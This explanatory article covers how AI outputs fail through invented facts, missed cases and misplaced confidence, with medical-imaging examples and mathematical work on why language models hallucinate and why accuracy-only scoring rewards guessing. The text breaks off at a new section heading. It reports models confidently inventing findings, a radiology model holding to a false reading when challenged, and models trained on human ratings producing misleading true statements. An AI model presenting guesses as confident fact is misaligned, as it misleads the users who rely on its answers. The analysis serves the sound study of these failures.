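# Invented facts, missed cases and misplaced confidence: how AI outputs fail and how the failures are measured

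## What the three errors are and how they are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text, read medical images and sort incoming cases by urgency. Three errors that occur in very different systems are hard to notice because the faulty output has the same form as a correct one. An *invented fact* is a false or unsupported statement that a system presents as fact; researchers usually call it a hallucination. A *missed case*, or false negative in statistics, is one that the system should have flagged or reported but did not. *Misplaced confidence* is a firm answer to a kind of input the system was not built to handle.

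One example of invented facts is a court brief that a New York lawyer prepared with the chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. Most of the judicial decisions it cited did not exist. A missed case could occur with the program tested in *Classification Performance of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Common Skin Lesions* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which sorts photographs from Korean emergency departments into hives, shingles and cellulitis (a bacterial skin infection). If a patient's leg is red and swollen because of a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can travel to the lungs and kill, the program will still return one of the three skin conditions because it has no other labels. The paper raises this possibility, but its test included no such patient. An example of misplaced confidence comes from the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), in which testers gave a radiology model a synthetic X-ray image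 that contained an apple. The model reported a left breast prosthesis, and gave the same reading with high confidence when the testers challenged it.

One output can contain all three errors. Suppose software made for adults prints "no fracture" under the X-ray of a child's broken wrist. The statement is false, the fracture is a missed case, and the output carries no sign of doubt even though the makers did not test the software on children. The three errors differ mostly in how they are counted. Researchers count invented facts among the statements a system makes and missed cases among the real cases it is given. To find misplaced confidence, they compare how sure the system appears with how often it is right.

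*MIRAGE* (2026) documents a mixture of the first and third errors. When models were asked about images they had never been given, they described them in detail, down to car licence plates and nodules in the brain. In medical tests with Google's Gemini-3-Pro, the invented findings were skewed towards disease, and some would have required a surgeon. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, a model could therefore report a melanoma. *MIRAGE* also proposes a check, which is to ask the same questions without the images and see whether the pattern of answers changes. If it hardly changes, the original answers did not depend on the images.

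These systems produce right and wrong outputs by the same process, so the two look alike. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary; the software picks one of the likelier tokens, appends it and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Common training and scoring methods also reward guessing over leaving an answer blank. A classifier instead computes a score for each input, usually between 0 and 1, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold that people have chosen. A lower threshold means fewer missed cases and more false alarms. The skin program has no such threshold. It divides a total probability of 1 among its three labels and returns the most probable one, so it cannot label a clot "none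 of these".

### Hits, misses and false alarms

For a system that flags cases, every outcome falls into one of four cells. The table shows a hypothetical system that examines 10,000 cases, of which 1% are real. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of other cases it does not flag, is 95%.

| | System flags the case | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
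| Case is real (100) | Hit: 90 | Missed case: 10 |
| Case is not real (9,900) | False alarm: 495 | Correct rejection: 9,405 |

The system raises 585 flags and 90 of them are right, so its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only about 15%. The cause is the low *base rate*, meaning how common real cases are among everything the system examines. Five per cent of 9,900 is a far larger number than 90% of 100. With sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and base rate *p*, the general formula is

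positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

At a base rate of 10%, the same system would produce 900 hits and 450 false alarms, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. A positive predictive value measured in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, therefore does not apply to screening the general public.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system sorts correctly, is the most misleading of these figures. The imaginary system scores 94.95%, while a system that flagged nothing would score 99% despite missing all 100 real cases.

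The same thing happens with real software. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports a test of adult chest X-ray software on 2,273 images of patients aged 18 or younger. A radiologist's reading served as the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which researchers check an output. Sensitivity was 67.2%, specificity 91.1%, positive predictive value 57.7% and accuracy 87.5%. These figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed an abnormality. Software that never flagged anything would therefore have been about 85% accurate, less than three points below the tested software, which missed about a third of the findings.

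Missed cases also take a lot of work to count, because false alarms are discovered when someone follows up a flagged case, and nobody follows up the unflagged ones. In the example, 9,405 of the 9,415 unflagged cases are correct rejections, so an auditor who drew unflagged cases at random would have to read about 940 for each miss. Any published sensitivity depends on someone having established the truth about the unflagged cases.

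### Stated confidence and the option not to answer

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* illustrates it with a weather forecast, where it should rain on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A system might give 100 answers, 80 with 95% confidence and 20 with 60% confidence. If 76 of the 80 are right, accuracy in that group is 95% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If 8 of the 20 are right, accuracy is 40% and the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 4 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

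A program with a small calibration error can still make serious mistakes. One that assigned a probability of 1% to each of the 10,000 cases in the table would be perfectly calibrated but would find none of the real ones. Because calibration error is an average, it can also hide the errors that matter most. The skin program of Lee and colleagues had a calibration error of only 0.02 on 100 photographs from a hospital that had not contributed to its development. It gave 84 of them a probability of 1.00 and was right on 83. It labelled the other, a case of shingles, as hives, apparently because of the skin around the rash. A map of the image regions that most influenced the decision mainly highlighted areas outside the lesion.

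*Abstention* means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", and *coverage* is the share of inputs on which a system does answer. Lee and colleagues worked out what would happen if the skin program deferred to a person whenever its highest probability fell below a chosen level:

| Lowest probability at which the program answers | Coverage | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (it always answers) | 100% | 96 of 100 |
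| 0.80 | 94% | 92 of 94 |
| 0.99 | 88% | 87 of 88 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the program would have withheld two of its four errors along with four correct answers. None of the thresholds tested would have withheld the shingles error, which had a stated probability of 1.00. This kind of abstention works only if a system is less confident when it is wrong. It also requires a person to review the deferred cases, since any that nobody reads become missed cases.

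The Korean test could not show whether confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs, because every patient in it had one of the three diseases. In an older experiment, reported in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, a model that separated melanoma from benign lesions was about as confident on two types of lesion absent from its training as it was on melanomas. Training the model with an explicit option to abstain did not make it better at choosing when to answer. The developers of the radiology model that mistook an apple for a prosthesis acknowledge that no confidence signal can fully remove such errors, because an unfamiliar object may resemble a familiar one. Their product therefore has a separate gate that rejects inputs it identifies as foreign before they reach a report.

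### The intended domain

What counts as foreign depends on the system's *intended domain*: the inputs, users and conditions for which its makers built and tested it. Engineers of self-driving cars define this formally as the *operational design domain*, which lists the kinds of road, speeds, weather and times of day in which a car may drive itself. Outside those limits the car should hand over control or come to a safe stop. Medical software has a rougher equivalent in the patients and uses named on its label. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 17% of the AI devices approved by the US regulator are labelled for use in children.

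A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. Erdman and colleagues deliberately created one by training classifiers on mainly adult chest X-rays to recognise an abnormally large heart, then running them on X-rays of healthy children up to the age of ten. They used four collections of training images and set each classifier's threshold to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity on adult images. A child's heart is larger in relation to the chest than an adult's, and the younger the children were, the more often the classifiers flagged them as diseased (a correlation of −0.93 between age and the rate of false alarms). The trend appeared with all four training collections, and matching the contrast of the children's images to the adults' did not remove it. Among healthy adults, the rate of false alarms showed no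 consistent trend with age.

The shift caused false alarms here, but it can also cause missed cases. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, includes a comparison of two programs that look for small growths in the lungs on CT scans, both developed on adults. With two false alarms allowed per scan, the sensitivity of one fell from 83.9% in adults to 68.4% in children, and that of the other fell from 95.5% to 53.1%. No one could have predicted from the adult scores which program would do better in children. The review attributes the drop to the size of the children's growths, which were about half as wide on average (5.4 against 11.0 millimetres). If that is correct, the size of the growth determines whether a case falls within the programs' domain, and the patient's age is only a rough guide.

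### False to the source or false to the world

Invented facts do not fit the four-cell table well, because free text has no fixed list of cases. Someone has to divide the text into claims and decide what would make each claim true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the error count depends on the second step. Suppose a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where he lives, and answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would count this answer as an error because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general knowledge would not, because it is true.

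Machine translation researchers were the first to use the word "hallucination" for language software, and they meant output that was unconnected to the input sentence. Researchers who study summaries then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. It later became standard to distinguish *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something that can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the source. As people began to ask models questions without supplying a document, the word spread to any fluent statement that is false about the world.

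To bring these uses together, Liu and colleagues require every test to specify a reference that fixes what is true, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. They apply this to a news article about a company that earned $2.1 billion in a quarter, less than analysts had expected. A model's summary gives the revenue correctly, but its other two claims, that the company beat expectations and that its chief executive praised the strong performance, are false. The error rate is therefore two in three if claims are counted and one in one if outputs are counted. The choice of unit matters more as texts grow longer. If 98% of claims were true and errors fell independently, an answer with 20 claims would still contain at least one false claim about a third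 of the time. The unified definition does not count an unknown claim, one that cannot be verified, as a hallucination, whereas the older standard for summaries does.

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) object in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that all such categories describe how a text relates to a reference and leave out the reader. A hedged falsehood that the reader discounts gets the same label as a firm one that the reader acts on, though it does less harm. The researchers asked 193 people to rate chatbot answers from −1 to +1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for the possibility of checking sources and 0.09 for freedom from deceptive presentation. The participants wrote prompts intended to provoke errors and nobody checked the answers, so the ratings measure impressions. Still, the ratings suggest that readers object to how answers are presented at least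 as much as to the errors themselves.

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

In psychiatry a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, but a language model perceives nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed "confabulation" instead, the clinical word for a false memory that fills a gap without intent to deceive, and argued that a better metaphor would improve understanding. NIST, the US standards institute, adopted the word in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for false content that a system presents confidently, and noted a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to machines. Much the same complaint applies to "confabulation", since it is also a clinical term. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, would keep both words, using "confabulation"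 for chatbots and "hallucination" for speech recognition software, which sometimes transcribes words that nobody spoke, especially during silence or unclear speech. They regard both words as analogies between behaviours that have quite different underlying mechanisms.

The replacement has not brought agreement, because "confabulation" now has several meanings too. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* restricts it to wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for almost the opposite, an answer that stays wrong however one rephrases the question. They use "semantic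 illusion" for an error that some rephrasing or change of settings corrects, which would include the wrong sotorasib answer. Researchers also classify a stock example differently. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people and models tend to answer "two", although it was Noah's ark. De Boer and colleagues give this as a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues use it as their prime example of a semantic illusion.

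Other critics want a word that refers to truth instead of perception or memory. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, and several writers apply the term to chatbots, which produce true and false sentences by the same procedure. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures this indifference with a "Bullshit Index". It found that training on human ratings was associated with more indifference to truth, and in particular with more statements that are true but misleading, which a count of invented facts would miss. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that the charge has implausible implications when one applies Frankfurt's definition strictly, and that such rhetoric hinders sensible policy in schools and universities. There is also evidence that language models have usable internal signals of their own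 uncertainty, which fits poorly with complete indifference, though the user often doesn't see those signals.

Because of this confusion, published error rates may not measure the same thing. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but four had done so in their own work. A score that combines the two counts "I don't know" the same way as an invented answer.

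They then re-examined 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using factual questions and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. To sort the failures, they asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, varying the instructions and settings. When they asked only for an answer, 62% of the failures were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% counted as expressed uncertainty. When they also invited the models to say "I don't know", the shares became 64%, 4% and 32%. Seven detection methods that rely on uncertainty gave their highest hallucination scores to questions in the uncertainty group, and on average missed half of the remaining confabulations.

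Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly detect expressed uncertainty, but their labelling makes this less clear. They put a question in the uncertainty group if the model expressed doubt under any of the conditions and never answered correctly. The model's reply to the original wording, the only wording the detectors received, may still have been a confident falsehood, which a detector would have been right to flag. The figure for missed confabulations is also unreliable, because it rests on 4% of the failures and varied widely between detectors. The correction results are firmer. With the answer-only instructions, the same seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. A claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations" can therefore depend heavily on which of these two errors the test contains.

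## Mathematical results on why language models invent facts

Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers use examples, ratings and rewards to make the base model answer questions usefully. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyze each stage mathematically. They argue that pretraining leads to invented facts even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, first published the work as a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

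### The is-it-valid problem

The first argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. Every plausible text belongs either to a set *V* of valid texts or to a set *E* of errors, which are texts containing at least one falsehood. "I don't know" belongs to *V*. The training text follows a probability distribution *p* that gives errors zero probability. The model is a second distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to *E*.

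Now imagine a test in which a coin toss decides between two kinds of example: a text drawn from the training distribution, or an error picked uniformly at random from *E*. The *is-it-valid problem* is to tell which kind one has been given. A language model can serve as a classifier for this test because it already assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the text is labelled valid; otherwise it is labelled an error. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

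err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many ways to be wrong. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.5%. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Let *T* be the set of texts that the classifier labels valid. Then δ = |*p̂*(*T*) − *p*(*T*)|, the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to *T*. Calibration here concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence that a chatbot expresses to a user.

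The proof treats the two kinds of wrong label separately. The model gives each error that the classifier accepts a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the test picks it with probability 1/(2|*E*|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The other wrong labels are on valid texts that fall below the threshold. If these texts have total probability *b* in the training distribution, they add *b*/2 to err_iiv. The model must give texts below the threshold a total probability of at least *b* − δ. At most |*V*| of those texts are valid, and each has probability at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total. The remainder, at least *b* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, is on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

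Suppose the training data don't include a certain person's birthday and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. Its only error is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound then gives an error rate of at least about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

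A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that, in this example, never appears in the training text, so δ equals 1 and the lower bound on errors falls below zero. A base model can therefore avoid errors on unlearnable facts only by departing from the distribution it was trained to match.

Pretraining works against such a departure. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over the training text. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor *s*, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the loss with respect to *s*, at *s* = 1, has magnitude δ. If δ were large, this adjustment would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make it should end up with a small δ. OpenAI's calibration plots for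 GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint in the preprint, are consistent with this argument. They show that the base model was well calibrated and the post-trained model was less so. However, the plots cover multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence about the probabilities of whole texts.

Because the theorem ties invented facts to misclassification, any known cause of misclassification is also a possible cause of invented facts. One such cause is using the wrong kind of model. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the previous two, so they could not use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of…" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If those are the only possible endings and the sentence is equally likely to begin with "She" or "He", any trigram model is wrong at least half the time. In a more recent example,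 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. Language models receive words as tokens, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

### Facts that appear only once

Other facts follow no pattern that any model could learn. A person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can know it only from a text that mentions it. How often a base model should fail on such facts depends on how many of them are missing from its training data, which nobody can count directly. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this. The share of items in a sample that occur exactly once is close to the probability that the next item will be new. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays ten times. Einstein's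 and Marie Curie's are mentioned four times each, and two other people's are mentioned once each, in their obituaries. Two of the ten mentions are therefore of birthdays that occur only once, so there is roughly a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone new.

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* combines this estimate with the is-it-valid bound. Since the training data contain nothing about an unseen person's birthday, one can imagine that the date is drawn by lot after training has finished. On average, the classifier then does no better than a coin toss on the questions about unseen people, however it labels the dates. So err_iiv is at least about half the unseen share, and the factor of 2 in the bound turns this into the whole unseen share. If sr is the once-seen share and *N* the number of training examples, then for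 birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The paper's best-known example comes from this formula. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That minimum of 20% is an approximation for very large *N*. With δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million.

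The errors fall on facts the model has never seen, and the once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many of those there are. The supplement illustrates this with a calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen, including those it saw once. For unseen people, it answers "I don't know" at the same rate as in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the once-seen share, so the lower bound is nearly the best possible. Adding "I don't know" to the training text is therefore not a full remedy, because a calibrated model reproduces the text's rate of abstention and has to guess whenever it does not abstain on an unseen fact.

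Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the earlier version of this result, for models that generate text without a prompt and cannot abstain. They pointed out that it does not explain non-existent references, one of the most notorious kinds of invented fact. Authors and publishers want their work noticed, so a real article's title usually appears in many places, and few titles should be once-seen. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model must store many other kinds of information in the same parameters. If so, a better model or a database of titles could remove these errors without contradicting the theorem.

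In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether models invent more facts when more of their training facts appear only once. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose, so a slope below one does not contradict it. They also found a positive relationship in language models fine-tuned on biographies. They then deliberately made models overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut invented facts by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight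 configurations. The coefficients varied considerably between models and datasets, so the experiments support the direction of the effect more than its size. None of these studies measured the once-seen share for a commercial chatbot's full training data and compared it with the errors of its base model.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The bound applies to base models, but the public uses post-trained ones. According to Kalai and colleagues, invented facts persist after post-training because of how developers compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero, even if it is 1 in 365.

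If a wrong answer instead loses *L* points, the expected score of an answer is *q* − *L*(1 − *q*), which is above zero only if *q* is greater than the threshold *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 3, *t* is 3/4, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Giving 1 point for a correct answer, *t* points for abstaining and 0 for an error creates the same incentive without negative scores. Subtracting *t* from each of these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives back the penalty version. For example, with *t* = 0.75, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3.

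| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | *L* = 1 (*t* = 0.5) | *L* = 3 (*t* = 0.75) | *L* = 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every column. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) shows how heavily high thresholds penalize errors by measuring how far a model falls short of a perfect score. By this measure, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, one error therefore loses as many points as ten abstentions.

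Some school exams deduct points for wrong answers, as India's engineering entrance exam does and earlier versions of the American SAT did, but most AI tests do not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential AI tests and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help with the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" may still score lower than an invented answer.

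Two smaller OpenAI models show how much the choice of score matters. Kalai and colleagues gave both of them SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the models were told that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% correct, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy in the first run was therefore due to abstaining more often, not to a lack of knowledge.

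### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state their scoring rule in each question, an approach they call an *open rubric*. Developers could then no longer object that a penalty was arbitrary or hidden, and one model could do well at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. To see what difference an open rubric makes, the researchers asked whether a developer would adopt a simple technique against invented facts, in which a model answers the question twice and compares its answers. The system returns the first answer if the two agree and abstains otherwise.

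They ran SimpleQA on four leading models in February 2026, with and without this check. Each cell in the table shows the average score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
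| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check raised every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

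The two accuracy columns are less directly comparable than they look. When the stated penalty was zero, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a procedure that chose the better of the two answers. This procedure, not the check that had lowered accuracy, produced the gains of 0.01 or 0.02 in that column. The columns for a penalty of 1 are a fairer comparison, and there the check helped even when the rule was unstated. Most of its advantage therefore came from penalising errors. Stating the rule also raised the unchecked scores of all four models, with the largest increase for Grok 4, from 0.02 to 0.22.

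The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a cautious system look worse. It does not test whether such scores led developers to train models that guess, or whether changing the scores would lead to better models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that, in practice, users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be. A model that abstains well under a stated rule would still have to infer the stakes of an ordinary question.

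Other experiments suggest that models respond only weakly to stated penalties. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty in the prompt and compared each decision on whether to answer with the one that the model's stated confidence would justify. Models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for an error far outweighed the reward. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that the open model Gemma 3 27B did abstain according to its confidence, but gave that confidence too little weight against the threshold in its instructions. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

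Mathematically equivalent penalties and rewards may also affect models differently in practice. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews earlier experiments. In one, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In another, models made better choices when they decided whether to answer as a separate step. Training has not reliably solved the problem. One model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in its prompt did not adjust its decisions to the threshold, whereas models each trained for a single penalty did well at high penalties. Even a model that followed the rule perfectly would need to know its own chance of being right, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule does not ensure this.

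### Are invented facts inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a different method to reach a much stronger conclusion, that the correct answers can be defined so that every model in a list is wrong on infinitely many questions. The method is a diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a list of models *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as all those that finish within a polynomial time limit, and a list of all possible questions *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The correct answer to *s*₀ is defined to differ from the answer of *h*₀, the correct answer to *s*₁ to differ from those of *h*₀ and *h*₁, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong on every question from its own position onwards. More training data or a larger model does not help, because the list already includes the improved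 model.

The correct answers in this proof are chosen so that the models fail, so the proof gives no reason to expect errors on birthdays or court cases. Xu and colleagues also name some real tasks that certain models cannot do, such as listing every string of *n* letters over a two-letter alphabet. There are more than a billion such strings at *n* = 30, and a system whose running time grows only polynomially with *n* cannot list them all once *n* is large enough. But failing to finish such a list is very different from inventing a fact.

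Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but reject its practical significance. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. If half of all questions asked were one character long, a quarter two characters, an eighth three and so on, infinitely many possible questions would be longer than 20 characters, but only about one in a million questions asked would be. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data drawn from the same distribution as the questions, some learner can make the probability of an error as small as one likes. Their learner memorises answers, and the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. The proof refutes the claim that the diagonal argument explains everyday errors, but it offers no practical way to remove them.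 It is also compatible with the once-seen result, since a model with that much data would have few unseen facts left.

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer the questions in its database and well-formed sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never invent a fact. Their bound permits this because the program is not calibrated in the sense of a small δ. Kalai and Vempala had already warned that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable, and Vempala said in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that post-training could in principle reduce it to zero. The dispute is partly about definitions. Xu and colleagues formally define hallucination as any output other than the one correct string, which would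 include "I don't know". But in their discussion they exempt refusals, and claim only that a model which answers some unseen questions will be wrong in some possible world.

Giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent invented facts. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) looked for the simplest property that makes them unavoidable in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define *innovation* as giving any probability to statements that are not in the training data. If the training data are all true, a model that never innovates cannot invent a fact. With probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, a model that does innovate has some chance of producing a falsehood, where *K* is the largest possible number of true statements and |*U*| is the number of unseen statements. False statements far outnumber true ones, so this probability is close to 1, and innovation almost exactly determines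 whether a model hallucinates. The rate of innovation also sets a lower limit on the rate of hallucination. If *K*/|*U*| is one in a million and a model gives 30% of its probability to unseen statements, then with 99% probability at least 29.99% of its output is false.

This result depends on the strong assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data. That is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new sums. The framework also treats a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have produced it. Das and Srivastava relaxed this requirement in a small experiment with simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each new output could be a review, and the share they rejected closely tracked the share of outputs that were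 new. Such models have little ability to generalise, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce invented facts while still letting a model say new things, as post-training tries to do.

The database program avoids errors by answering very little. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) gives a limit on how much an error-free system could answer when asked whether sentences are theorems of a formal mathematical theory. The limit holds for any consistent theory rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. No program that always stops can answer "yes" to every sentence provable in the theory and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on sentences that are neither. The "yes" answers of such a program would form a computable set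 containing all the provable sentences and none of the refutable ones, and logicians proved long ago that no such set exists.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. A program allowed to run forever could search for a proof and a refutation at the same time and answer as soon as it found either, but it would never answer if the sentence could be neither proved nor refuted. The limit also disappears in simpler areas, such as arithmetic with only addition, where a procedure can settle every question. Imamura presents the result as a worst case, not an estimate of how often real systems err. On an ordinary factual question, a system's accuracy usually depends on whether it has access to the answer.

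### What search tools change

A model cannot learn a birthday that never appears in its training data, but if it retrieves a page that states the date from a search engine or database, it only has to copy the date correctly. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for copying errors, because a system can check its output against the source and discard what does not match. They also note that a database can help even if it holds nothing beyond the training data, since it stores facts more reliably than a model's parameters do. Xu and colleagues say that their general theorem does not apply to a model with external knowledge, because that model receives information about the truth that its training samples did not contain.

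Web search does not change the scoring argument. Some birthdays are not published anywhere, and when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing. A model may also fail to search. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. The models either did not or could not search the web, and they gave three different wrong expansions.

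## Mathematical results on missed cases and misplaced confidence

### Where to set the threshold

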